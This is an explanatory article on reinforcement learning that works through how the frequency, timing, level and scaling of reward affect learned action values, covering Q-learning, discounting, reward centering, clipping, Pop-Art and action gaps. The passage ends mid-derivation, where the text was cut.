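# How the frequency, timing and source of reward shape the values that reinforcement learning agents learn

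## What does a reinforcement learning agent learn when it learns values?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Reward is a number the agent receives after an action, and negative numbers are penalties. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to play backgammon and Go, steer simulated gliders and, more recently, train language models.

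Whoever sets up the training has to decide which outcomes earn reward, how often reward arrives, how soon it follows the action, and whether a program or a person supplies it. Two schemes that reward the same final outcome can still leave an agent with quite different estimates of what its actions are worth, and sometimes with different behaviour. A very small example can introduce most of the terms needed to explain why.

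### A corridor with a goal

As an example, an agent moves along a corridor of three squares, numbered 1 to 3 from left to right, with a goal just beyond square 3. The agent starts in square 1 and moves left or right on each step. Moving left in square 1 leaves it where it is. Entering the goal earns a reward of +1, and every other step earns 0.

The squares are the states of this task and the two moves are its actions. More generally, a state is the information an agent has about its situation when it acts, such as the position on the board for a chess program or the text so far for a language model. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions. It can be random, as in "toss a coin in every square".

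The agent's objective is the return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones usually counted for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, an agent that walks straight from square 1 to the goal receives its +1 on the third step, after two steps of delay, so its return is 0.9² = 0.81. With γ = 1, a run of three steps and a run of three thousand would both have a return of 1, so the reward would not favour the shorter run. In *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) ask students why a robot that earns an undiscounted +1 for escaping from a maze shows no improvement at escaping.

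The corridor is an episodic task: each run, or episode, ends when the agent reaches the goal, and the next one starts in square 1. A continuing task never ends. If reaching the goal put the agent straight back in square 1 without ending the run, the return from square 1 would include the rewards of every later lap and would be about 2.99 instead of 0.81.

The value of a state is the return an agent can expect from that state under a given policy. Under the policy "always move right", the three squares of the episodic corridor have values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Under the coin-tossing policy, their values are only about 0.43, 0.52 and 0.74, because the agent wastes steps going back and forth. Value is also different from reward. Square 1 never gives a reward, but it has a value of 0.81 when the agent always moves right.

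An action value, written Q(s,a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. Suppose the policy is to move right. In square 2, moving right has a value of 0.9, and moving left has a value of 0.9³ = 0.729 because the agent then needs three more steps to reach the goal. An agent with action values needs no map of the corridor, because it can look up the values for its current square and take the action with the larger one.

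### How a reward's influence moves backwards

The agent does not start out with these numbers. Watkins (1989), in *Learning from Delayed Rewards*, introduced a simple way to learn them, called Q-learning. The agent keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. Each time it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′, it changes that one entry:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

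The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state. The first two terms in the brackets add up to a new estimate, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next action estimated to be best. The full brackets give the difference between this estimate and the old one, and the step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves towards the new estimate. The goal has a value of 0 because no reward follows it.

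In this example, α = 0.5, γ = 0.9, every entry starts at 0, and the agent happens to walk straight to the goal in each of its first three episodes. In the first episode, the moves out of squares 1 and 2 change no entries, because they earn no reward and lead to squares whose entries are all 0. The move out of square 3 earns +1, so its entry becomes 0 + 0.5 × (1 + 0 − 0) = 0.5.

In the second episode, the move from square 2 still earns no reward, but it now leads to a square with an entry of 0.5, so square 2's entry becomes 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0) = 0.225. Square 1's entry stays at zero until the third episode, when it becomes 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.225, or about 0.10.

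| Value of moving right | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After episode 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After episode 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| After episode 3 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| Eventually | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The reward's influence travels back one square per episode because the agent updates each entry from the one after it. Other methods spread it faster, such as n-step methods, which Sutton and Barto explain strengthen the last n actions before the reward at once, rather than only the last one as a one-step method does.

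*Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) proved that the table converges with probability 1, from any starting entries, to the action values of the best possible policy. The proof requires bounded rewards and a table with a separate entry for every pair of state and action. The agent must keep trying every action in every state indefinitely, and the step sizes must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite.

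### Sparse and dense reward

The corridor's reward is sparse, meaning that it is zero on most steps. Until the agent first reaches the goal, every update uses only zeros, so every value in the table stays at zero. An agent choosing at random needs 12 steps on average to get from square 1 to the goal. In a corridor of 100 squares, it would need an average of 10,100 steps, and the first success would change only one entry in the table. Sutton and Barto warn that an agent with sparse reward may wander aimlessly for long periods, a problem that Marvin Minsky called the "plateau problem" in 1961.

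Dense reward is informative on most steps. For example, a reward of +0.1 for each step towards the goal and −0.1 for each step away from it immediately distinguishes a move left from a move right. Frequent reward is not necessarily dense. A penalty of −1 on every step is the same for both moves, so the agent can distinguish them only by the total penalty over a whole run.

### Level, spread and ranking

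Any set of action values has a level, a spread and a ranking. The level is the overall size of the values, including any part that all states and actions share. The spread is how far apart the values of different actions in one state are, and the ranking is their order. A related quantity, the action gap, is the difference between the values of the best and second-best actions in a state. In square 2, the gap is 0.9 − 0.729 = 0.171.

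These properties can change independently, and whether a change affects behaviour depends on how the agent uses values to choose actions. A greedy agent always takes the action with the highest value. A softmax agent chooses each action with probability proportional to e^Q(s,a), so actions with higher values are more likely, but none is ruled out. Here is what each agent would do in square 2 if its two action values changed.

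| Alteration | Right | Left | Greedy choice | Softmax chance of right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.729 | Right | 54% |
| Add 10 to both | 10.9 | 10.729 | Right | 54% |
| Multiply both by 10 | 9 | 7.29 | Right | 85% |
| Swap them | 0.729 | 0.9 | Left | 46% |

A greedy agent uses only the ranking of its action values. If those values were exact, adding a million to all of them, or shrinking every gap between them to a billionth of its size, would not change its behavior. This is the main reason to doubt that larger values, which more frequent reward often produces, must by themselves change what an agent does. But the argument holds only if the agent is purely greedy and its values are exact, and a learning agent rarely meets either condition.

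An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate may never find out that another is better, so designers usually add some randomness to make it explore. With the softmax rule, the amount of randomness depends directly on the spread of the estimates, as the table shows. With the other common rule, ε-greedy, the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and the top-ranked action otherwise. It needs only the ranking to choose, but the gap between the best action's value and the random action's value still determines how much reward it loses by exploring.

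The level of reward affects exploration through the agent's starting estimates. Sutton and Barto describe setting every starting estimate far above any realistic reward. Whatever the agent tries then turns out worse than estimated, so that estimate falls, and even a greedy agent moves on to actions it has not tried. Starting estimates that are too low can have the opposite effect. Suppose every step in the corridor gave a reward of +0.1 and all estimates started at 0. If a greedy agent first moved left, into the wall, its estimate for left would become positive while its estimate for right stayed at 0, so it would keep walking into the wall.

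Estimation error can also change how an agent ranks its actions. In square 1 the action gap is only 0.081, so an error of 0.1 in one of the two estimates can reverse their order. An error shared by all the estimates doesn't change a greedy agent's choice, because it shifts them all equally. Taking the maximum of noisy estimates also introduces a bias. In an example from Sutton and Barto, many actions in a state all have a true value of 0, but some estimates are above 0 and some below. The largest estimate will be positive, so Q-learning will overrate that state and pass the excess back to the states before it. This bias can change the ranking because it inflates some actions more than others.

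Neural networks make small differences between values harder to learn. Most interesting tasks have too many states for a table, so designers train a network to compute the values instead. Because all states share the network's parameters, an update for one state also shifts the estimates for others. If the values are all around 100, a network that is accurate to 1% can be wrong by 1, which is enough to hide a gap of 0.171. The convergence proof does not cover neural networks, and Watkins and Dayan note that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly without a lookup table.

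Sometimes no ranking of actions produces a good policy. Sutton and Barto describe a three-square corridor with a penalty of −1 per step, in which the two moves have their effects swapped in the middle square. All three squares look identical in the agent's representation, so it can have only one value for left and one for right. With ε = 0.1, an ε-greedy agent must either go right nearly always, for an expected return of about −44, or go left nearly always, for about −82. Going right 59% of the time would get about −11.6, but the agent cannot represent that policy because it can only favor whichever move has the higher value.

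### Advantage, and learning without action values

Policy gradient methods can find such a policy because they adjust the action probabilities directly. To describe them it helps to define one more quantity. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average in that state:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

where V(s) is the value of the state. For the coin-tossing agent in square 3 of the original corridor, moving right has a value of 1 and moving left about 0.47. The average is about 0.74, so the advantages are +0.26 and −0.26. Adding 10 to every value would leave them unchanged. Advantage keeps the spread and the ranking and discards the level.

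In a policy gradient method, the policy is a function with adjustable parameters θ, typically a neural network that outputs a probability for each action. The agent acts, observes the return G that followed, and updates the parameters:

θ ← θ + α (G − b(s)) ∇ ln π(a|s)

The last factor is the direction in which to change the parameters to make the action just taken more probable. The number in front determines how far to move them, and whether to move along that direction or against it. The baseline b(s) is usually an estimate of the state's value, which makes G − b(s) a noisy estimate of the advantage. The update therefore makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected and less likely if it turned out worse.

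Subtracting a baseline does not change the average update, as Sutton and Barto show. The action probabilities always sum to 1, so the baseline's contribution to the update averages zero. But a baseline can greatly reduce the noise in the updates. Suppose the coin-tossing agent moves left in square 3 and then collects the average return of 0.47. For a simple softmax policy with a step size of 1 and no baseline, that positive return would raise the probability of left from 50% to about 62%, although left is the worse move. The agent would still learn to prefer right in the long run, because right's larger returns raise its probability more. With a baseline of 0.74, the same step lowers the probability of left to about 43%. So without a baseline, a high level of return can slow learning, but it does not change which policy is best.

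Most reinforcement learning on language models belongs to this family. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the policy is the model's output probabilities. There is no table of action values. Some systems train a second network to estimate state values as a baseline, while others use the average score of several answers to the same prompt. Either way, the model is updated according to how an answer scored relative to expectation, so adding a constant to every score has little effect.

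### Two meanings of "values"

The values in a Q-table are predictions of reward, whereas a person's values, in ordinary speech, are what that person cares about. Sutton and Barto treat reward as primary and values as secondary, and write that "the only purpose of estimating values is to achieve more reward". They also say that the reward signal defines the agent's goal. That is a sound way to specify the agent's problem, but it does not settle what, if anything, a trained agent aims at.

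The corridor shows that an agent's value estimates may not reveal what it cares about. After training, the agent walks right from every square. Both this behaviour and the entry of 0.9 for moving right in square 2 would fit an agent that aims at the goal, one that aims at reward, or one that has merely acquired a habit of moving right. If someone moved the goal to the left-hand end, the trained table would still send the agent right until new updates had sufficiently lowered the old estimates. A policy gradient agent may have no value estimates at all, yet people can still reasonably ask what it cares about. One can calculate how the pattern of reward changes value estimates, but whether it also determines what an agent comes to care about is disputed.

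## How does the frequency of reward change the size of learned values?

In a continuing task, the level of an agent's values depends on how much reward it collects per step on average. It makes little difference to the level whether that reward comes in many small amounts or a few large ones. To see why, let r̄ be the average reward per step that a policy earns in the long run, and split each reward into r̄ plus that step's deviation from it. The constant part alone has a return of

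r̄ + γr̄ + γ²r̄ + … = r̄ / (1 − γ)

so the value of a state is

V(s) = r̄ / (1 − γ) + D(s)

where D(s) is the expected discounted sum of the deviations, starting from state s. The first term is the same in every state, provided that the long-run average does not depend on where the agent starts. Only D(s) reflects the agent's current situation. The theory goes back to work by the mathematician David Blackwell in 1962.

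Here are three reward schedules with γ = 0.99.

| Reward | Average per step | Shared part, r̄/(1−γ) | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 every step | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 every tenth step | 0.1 | 10 | 9.6 | 10.5 |
| 10 every tenth step | 1 | 100 | 95.5 | 104.6 |

In the second row, the value is highest when the next step gives a reward, at 1/(1 − 0.99¹⁰) ≈ 10.5, and lowest just after a reward, when the next one is delayed by nine steps. Giving the same reward ten times as often therefore raises the level of the values tenfold, and so does making each reward ten times as large at the old frequency.

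The level also depends heavily on the discount factor. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the agent visits three states, A, B and C, in a fixed cycle. Moving from A to B earns 3 and the other two moves earn 0, so the average reward is 1.

| Discount factor | Shared part | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 6.15 | 3.93 | 4.92 |
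| 0.9 | 10 | 11.07 | 8.97 | 9.96 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 101.01 | 98.99 | 99.99 |

Without the shared part, the value of A changes only from 1.15 to 1.01. At γ = 0.99, the differences between the three states amount to about 1% of their values.

The shared part cancels out when an agent compares two actions, because an action value assumes that the agent takes one action and then follows the same policy. The long-run average is therefore the same whichever action comes first.

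### Adding to rewards and multiplying them

Adding a constant c to every reward in a continuing task adds c/(1 − γ) to every action value. Multiplying every reward by a positive number multiplies every action value by that number. Neither change affects the ranking of actions.

Mark Humphrys, a computer scientist at Dublin City University, proved a stronger result for agents that have only two possible rewards: r when some good event happens, and a smaller reward s when it does not. Let c be the expected discounted number of good events after action a, so that an event after k steps of delay counts as γᵏ, and let e be the same quantity for action b. The discounted number of all future steps is N = 1/(1 − γ), and every step without a good event pays s. In a state x, therefore,

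Q(x,a) = c·r + (N − c)·s

Q(x,b) = e·r + (N − e)·s

and subtracting one from the other gives

Q(x,a) − Q(x,b) = (c − e)(r − s)

Since r − s is positive, the better action is the one that leads to more or earlier good events. The sizes of the two rewards affect only the gap between the action values.

For example, rewards of (10, 9) and (10, 0) rank the actions the same way, but the differences between their values are ten times as large with (10, 0). Suppose the good event happens every tenth step, and the agent can choose an action that causes it immediately or one that delays it by nine steps. At γ = 0.99, the two actions have values of about 104.6 and 95.5 with rewards of (10, 0), and about 910.5 and 909.6 with rewards of (10, 9). Humphrys describes an agent with rewards like (10, 9) as getting an automatic bonus on every step, no matter what it does. The bonus makes the values much larger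 but doesn't help the agent tell which action is better.

The size of the differences did matter in Humphrys's own work, where several agents competed to choose the next action and an agent with more at stake was more likely to win. If their rewards depended on the same events, an agent with rewards of (8, 5) would be stronger than one with (2, 0), which would be stronger than one with (10, 9).

The theorem does not extend to three or more sizes of reward. In an example adapted from Humphrys's notes for Dublin City University, one action earns a medium reward of 1 on each of the next four steps and nothing on the fifth, while another earns nothing for four steps and then a large reward on the fifth. With γ = 0.99 and identical rewards afterwards, the second action is better only if the large reward is above about 4.1. Adding a constant to all the rewards still does not change the best policy,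 but changing one reward relative to the others can.

### Why episodes are different

The proof relies on N being the same for every action. In an episodic task, N may differ between actions, because an episode of T steps has a discounted length of (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), or T when γ = 1. A constant bonus on every step then adds more to long episodes than to short ones.

Suppose γ = 1 and an agent can either finish a task in 5 steps for a reward of 10 or wander for 20 steps and earn nothing. Finishing has the higher return, 10 compared with 0. With a bonus of 1 per step, finishing has a return of 15 and wandering has a return of 20, so an agent that maximises return will wander. Any bonus above two thirds per step reverses the ranking.

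A penalty on each step can give early failure a higher return than reaching the goal. Suppose the goal is 15 steps away and worth 10, and the agent can also fall into a pit after 2 steps for a reward of 0. With a penalty of 1 per step, the return is −5 for reaching the goal and −2 for falling into the pit.

In both cases, the constant changes the ranking because the agent stops receiving it when the episode ends. Ending an episode is mathematically equivalent to entering a state that the agent can never leave and where every reward is 0, so a bonus on all other steps makes finishing relatively worse. If a new episode began immediately and its rewards also counted, the agent that finishes in 5 steps would average a reward of 2 per step and the wandering agent would average 0. The bonus would raise these averages to 3 and 1, leaving their order unchanged.

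Counting the rewards that come after a restart can make a large difference to how an agent behaves. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, trained simulated robots to move forward and restarted them whenever they were about to fall. In the episodic version, the agent could earn no more reward after a fall. In the continuing version, it lost 10 points but the rewards after the restart still counted. With the SAC algorithm, the humanoid robot trained on the continuing version restarted about 164 times in 10,000 steps, compared with 1.4 times for the one trained on the episodic version. It still earned more reward per step (8.0 against 6.2).

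A reward formula can also include a constant bonus or penalty unintentionally. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) studied imitation learning, in which a second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a step came from an expert rather than from the agent. Two common reward formulas are −log(1 − D), which is always positive, and log D, which is always negative. With the positive formula, agents can earn more by looping near the expert's path than by finishing. In one example, the expert takes two steps to the goal. An agent that goes back after the first step and repeats it gets a return of about 1.06, against 0.77 for copying the expert exactly. People who reward an agent generously can create the same kind of loop. With the negative formula, agents tend to end episodes early. Kostrikov and colleagues' solution is to learn a reward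 for the state after the episode ends, instead of assuming that it is 0.

The same biases can make a poor imitation method look good. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports that agents learned to complete some simple tasks without any expert demonstrations, just because finishing stopped the penalties.

A bonus for survival can be useful when staying alive helps the agent reach the real goal. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) compared bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 per step for a simulated walking robot, then tested the trained robots without the bonus. A bonus of 1 worked best. Without a bonus, the agent struggled to discover a basic walk, and with a bonus of 5 it collected the bonus and neglected the other parts of the reward.

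### Why a large level slows learning

Designers usually start an agent's estimates near zero, so if the true values are large, the agent needs many updates to reach them. Suppose a continuing task has one state, one action and a reward of 1 on every step. At γ = 0.99, the true value is 100. With a step size of 0.5, each Q-learning update sets the new estimate to 0.995 times the old one plus 0.5, which removes only 0.5% of the remaining error. Starting from zero, the estimate takes about 919 updates to get within 1% of the true value. At γ = 0.9, where the true value is 10, it takes about 90.

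Most agents have to do this for many states and actions, and the actions they try most can look better just because those estimates have had more time to rise, as with the agent that kept walking into the wall. A queueing task from Sutton and Barto's textbook shows how this can cause mistakes. Customers with one of four priorities ask to use one of ten servers. The agent can accept a customer, for a reward that increases with priority, or reject the customer, for a reward of 0. Wan, Naik and Sutton (2021), in *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, report that an agent with starting estimates of zero learns within a few steps to accept everyone, since every acceptance earns a positive reward. This policy earns about 2.2 per step, while the best policy earns close to 2.7 by keeping some servers free for higher-priority customers.

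In the Atari game Seaquest, a neural network has to learn differences between action values that are tiny compared with the values themselves. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports an average state value of about 15 and an average gap of about 0.04 between the values of the best and second-best actions. Large values also affect the size of updates. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) showed that under ordinary gradient descent, the updates to a network's lower layers grow with the square of the values it is learning. Doubling the values quadruples those updates, so a step size that suits one task can be far too large for another.

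The game Skiing is an extreme case, because it gives the agent a large penalty on every step. In *Return-based Scaling*, Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021) found that a network whose output started near zero could need 500 million frames of play before its average value was accurate. When they started the output at a more suitable number, the agent learned faster and exceeded human performance after 2 billion frames, whereas Agent57, an earlier system, had needed 78 billion. They ran each setting only three times and described the result as preliminary, but the change did not alter the task, so the result is good evidence that the level of the values caused much of the delay.

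One remedy is to learn the shared part once for all the actions in a state. Dueling networks do this with a separate output for the value of the state. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues, 2026) achieves a similar effect without extra parameters. The network produces a small number for each action, and a fixed final layer adds a multiple of their average to each one. If the network produces 3 and 1 and the layer adds twice their average, the action values are 7 and 5. Every update to one action then also moves the others, so the shared part rises faster. The layer improved overall results on 57 Atari games for both algorithms tested.

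### Subtracting the average reward

In a continuing task, an agent can avoid learning most of the shared part of its values by subtracting an estimate of the average reward from every reward. Naik and colleagues call this reward centering. In the simple version, the agent keeps a running average R̄ of the rewards and uses r − R̄ in place of r. If someone adds 100 to every reward, R̄ soon rises by 100 too, and the centered rewards return to what they were.

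Naik and colleagues tested centering in the queueing task, with 50 runs of 80,000 steps for each setting. This table shows the largest action values in states the agents visited near the end of training.

| Discount factor | Ordinary Q-learning | With centering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 26.6 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 268 | 0.4 |
| 0.999 | 1,434 | 0.5 |

An average reward of about 2.7 implies a level of 270 at γ = 0.99, and ordinary Q-learning's estimates had roughly reached it. At γ = 0.999 the level is 2,700, and the estimates were only about halfway there. Ordinary Q-learning also earned less reward at high discount factors, while Q-learning with centering did at least as well as the ordinary version at every discount factor. Naik and colleagues also added a constant between −8 and 8 to all the rewards. This did not change the best policy, but ordinary Q-learning learned at very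 different speeds depending on the constant. Centering removed almost all of this variation.

The simple version works less well when an agent learns about one policy from data that another policy collected, because the running average R̄ then describes the policy that collected the data. An error of k in the average shifts every value by k/(1 − γ). In a task with seven states, the policy that Naik and colleagues wanted to evaluate earned 0.25 per step, but the policy that collected the data spent more time near the larger reward and earned about 0.5. At γ = 0.99, that difference shifts every value by about 25. The estimates became more accurate while R̄ rose towards 0.25, then much less accurate as it continued towards 0.5.

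Q-learning is always in this position to some degree, since it estimates the values of the greedy policy while the agent explores. With a little random exploration the two policies are similar and the problem is small. For harder cases, Naik and colleagues use an idea from Wan, Naik and Sutton's earlier work and update R̄ from the error in the value estimates instead of from the rewards:

δ = r − R̄ + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

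Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + αδ

R̄ ← R̄ + ηαδ

where η sets how fast R̄ moves relative to the values. If rewards keep turning out higher than the current estimates imply, δ is positive on average and R̄ rises with the values. This value-based version converges for tables, but generally removes most of the shared part rather than all of it.

Wan and colleagues (2025) tested much larger tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo and six Atari games. Adding 100 to every reward in HalfCheetah, a running task, cut the improvement over random behaviour by 55% to 96%, depending on the algorithm. Subtracting 100 had similar effects, so the harm can't come only from estimates that start too low. Raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 also reduced performance in most tasks.

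Value-based centering eliminated the harm from the added constant and helped even without one. Across 15 MuJoCo tasks, the average gains for four algorithms ranged from 9% to 158%. The 158%, for SAC, is misleading because it comes almost entirely from a swimming task in which the score rose more than twentyfold. SAC's average gain in the other 14 tasks was about 7%. On Atari, DQN, a version of Q-learning with a neural network, gained about 11% on average. Large discount factors still hurt performance in many of the tasks, though much less than without centering. Naik and colleagues had found more favourable results in small tasks.

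It remains unclear which version of centering is best for neural networks. Wan and colleagues found value-based centering more effective overall, but the running average worked surprisingly well despite its theoretical weakness. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) uses the running average and cites evidence that it can work just as well with SAC. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (2026) argues that value-based centering can become unstable as networks get deeper, and that calculating the error differently reduces this instability.

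None of these methods applies directly to episodic tasks. If an agent receives −1 on every step until it reaches a goal, the average reward is −1. Subtracting it leaves a reward of 0 on every step, so the agent gains nothing by reaching the goal.

### Clipping, rescaling and growing rewards

Centering subtracts a constant from the rewards but does not reduce the differences between them. Those differences can be very large across Atari games, where scoring once may earn 1 point in one game and hundreds in another. The original DQN agent, from 2015, clipped every reward to the range from −1 to 1, which allowed the same settings to work across many games.

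In Pong, clipping changes nothing because all the rewards are already −1, 0 or 1. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can earn up to 1,600 points, but after clipping it is worth no more than eating a pellet. As van Hasselt and colleagues point out, a clipped agent in most of these games maximises how often it scores rather than how much. Humphrys's theorem shows that clipping preserves the ranking of actions if a game has only one size of positive reward and no negative ones, but can change which policy is best if there are several sizes. In Bowling, for example, a strike becomes no better than knocking down a single pin.

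Van Hasselt and colleagues developed Pop-Art to replace clipping. It keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the values the network is learning to predict, then subtracts the mean from each new value and divides by the standard deviation. Whenever the mean or standard deviation changes, Pop-Art adjusts the network's last layer so that existing predictions stay the same. Across 57 Atari games, the typical size of the network's updates varied by more than six orders of magnitude with unclipped rewards, almost four with clipping and less than two with Pop-Art.

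The Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man and scored higher as a result. It matched or beat the clipped agent in 32 of the 57 games, with a median difference of 0.4%. In some games, true rewards led to lower scores. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent learned to shoot the mothership quickly for a large bonus, while the clipped agent shot at everything that moved and earned more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues suggest that this was partly because both agents used a discount factor of 0.99, which gives little weight to rewards more than a dozen or so seconds ahead.

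The benefit is clearer when one agent learns many games at once, because games with large rewards can otherwise dominate its learning. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), a single agent playing all 57 games with unclipped rewards reached a median of 101% of human performance with Pop-Art and close to 0% without it. Schaul and colleagues tested a different way of rescaling errors and also found a large benefit for an agent learning ten sets of values together, but no meaningful difference for an agent learning one set. They think the second result is mainly due to Adam, the standard method for updating networks, which already compensates for much of the difference in scale.

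Pop-Art can fail when the size of rewards changes abruptly. In Asterix, the score counter goes back to zero at one million points, so the agent receives a reward of −1,000,000. Schaul and colleagues found that this repeatedly caused Pop-Art's performance to collapse. *Observe and Look Further* (2018) instead compresses values with a function similar to a square root, which shrinks large values far more than small ones. In its experiments, Pop-Art did significantly worse than this method, possibly because the agents trained on examples with very high rewards from the beginning.

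Rewards that grow during a task create a further problem, because an agent may have to earn small rewards before it can reach large ones. Dann and Thangarajah (2021), in *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning*, built two games to test this. In Exponential Pong, the reward doubles with every point the player has scored, up to a factor of about one million. In Ponglantis, the player must score 10 points at Pong to reach a second game, Atlantis, whose rewards are about 1,000 times as large. Pop-Art made little progress in Ponglantis, probably because, once it reached Atlantis, it began dividing all its training values by such a large number that the rewards from Pong became too small to learn from. The agent needed to play Pong well to get back to Atlantis. Compression did somewhat better in Ponglantis, but both methods essentially failed at Exponential Pong.

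Dann and Thangarajah's alternative, Spectral DQN, splits each reward into parts that fill buckets with widths of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. A reward of 6.5 fills the first two buckets and 87.5% of the third, so its parts are 1, 1 and 0.875. The network learns a separate value for each bucket, and the full action value is the sum of these values, each multiplied by its bucket's width. Unlike clipping, this preserves the difference between small and large rewards, but no part is larger than 1, and training gives the small-reward buckets about as much weight as the large-reward ones. The agent eventually beat the computer player comfortably at Exponential Pong. Its advantage was smaller in six ordinary Atari games, where it clearly outperformed both Pop-Art and compression in three and did worse than compression in one.

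## When does more frequent reward make good actions easier to tell from bad ones?

More frequent reward makes good actions easier to tell from bad ones if it increases the differences between action values by more than it increases the errors in the agent's estimates of them. A reward that arrives whatever the agent does raises all the action values equally, so the differences stay the same. Some kinds of frequent reward make the differences smaller.

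The action gap determines how much error a greedy agent can tolerate. If the two actions in a state have values of 0.9 and 0.8, the agent chooses correctly as long as each estimate is off by less than 0.05, which is half the gap. Once the errors are that small, reducing them further doesn't improve the choice.

Farahmand's *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* uses this fact to explain why agents often behave almost perfectly while their value estimates are still poor. Suppose a task has two actions and no estimate is off by more than e. The agent can then choose wrongly only in states where the gap is 2e or less, and each wrong choice loses at most 2e in value. Smaller errors therefore reduce both the number of states where the agent can choose wrongly and the value it can lose in each.

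How much this helps depends on how common small gaps are. If the share of states with a gap between 0 and t is at most proportional to t^ζ, the return the agent loses is at most proportional to e^(1+ζ), where e is the error. With ζ = 1, halving the error cuts this limit to a quarter. In Farahmand's example, a chain of 500 states with γ = 0.95, the error after k rounds of updates was proportional to 0.95^k, while the lost return was roughly proportional to 0.95^(1.85k). At those rates, 50 rounds reduce the error to about 8% of its original size and the lost return to less than 1%.

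So a small gap is often harmless, because an agent that confuses two nearly equal actions loses little reward. The main exception is a mistake the agent keeps repeating. *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an agent with an endless supply of cake. Eating cake earns a reward of 1 but has a 50% chance of moving the agent permanently to a bad state. Abstaining earns 0. The bad state is just bad enough that eating once and then abstaining forever has a value of −ε, where ε is a small positive number.

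The action gap is therefore only ε. But if an error of ε makes eating look better, the agent will eat every time, and its return will be −ε/(1 − γ/2), or about −2ε when γ is close to 1. In other tasks, the loss from repeating a mistake can exceed the action gap by much more. An agent that walks into a wall once loses only one step, but if it does so every time, it never reaches the goal.

Bellemare and colleagues tested ways of enlarging the gap without changing the rewards. One of them, advantage learning, adapts a method that Leemon Baird proposed in 1999. It subtracts an extra term from the usual Q-learning target:

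new target = r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − α [ max Q(s,b) − Q(s,a) ]

where the second maximum is over all the actions b in the current state and α is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1 (here it is not the step size). For the best action the brackets contain 0, so its value stays the same. For any other action, the new gap settles at the old gap plus α times the new gap, which makes it 1/(1 − α) times as large as before. With α = 0.9, the gap is ten times as large. Bellemare and colleagues proved that the best action remains the best if the agent can represent the values exactly.

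DQN trained with this rule scored significantly higher than ordinary DQN in 37 of 60 Atari games and lower in one. In a separate set of runs with DQN's original settings, the median improvement was 8.4%. A related gap-increasing rule helped a simulated cyclist that makes 100 decisions per second and has to reach a goal a kilometre away. The cyclist soon learned to ride to the goal with this rule, but at first circled it endlessly with ordinary updates.

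This is good evidence that changing the gaps can improve behaviour, because the rewards stayed the same. But advantage learning also lowered the network's value estimates, which had been too high, and that may account for some of the benefit. Larger gaps might also hinder exploration by making the order of an agent's action values change less often. Wiltzer, Bellemare and colleagues (2024), in *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, cite evidence that network updates often cause such changes, and that they help the agent explore.

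### Goal reward or step penalty?

In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) studied how the choice of reward affects learning speed on a chain of 60 states. The agent starts at the left end, and the goal is at the right end, 59 moves away. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, they compared a reward of 1 at the goal, a penalty of 1 on every step before the goal, and the two combined.

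The gap is smallest at the left-hand end, where a wrong move into the wall wastes one step. Anywhere else a wrong move wastes two, because the agent also has to come back. With reward only at the goal, moving right from the left-hand end has a value of 0.95^59 and moving left 0.95^60, so the gap is 0.95^59 × 0.05. With the penalty, a wasted step adds one more penalty at the end of the run, discounted over 59 steps, so the gap is 0.95^59.

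| Reward | Value at the left-hand end | Smallest gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at the goal | 0.0485 | 0.0024 |
| −1 per step | −19.03 | 0.0485 |
| Both | −18.98 | 0.0509 |

Sowerby and colleagues measured learning by counting the steps on which the agent's top-ranked action was correct. Q-learning did about equally well with the penalty and with the combination, and worse with only the goal reward. This is consistent with larger gaps making learning faster.

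However, the gaps are not the best explanation in this case. If a run reaches the goal after T steps, its return is γ^T with the goal reward. With the penalty, its return is

−(1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1)) = −(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) = 20γ^T − 20

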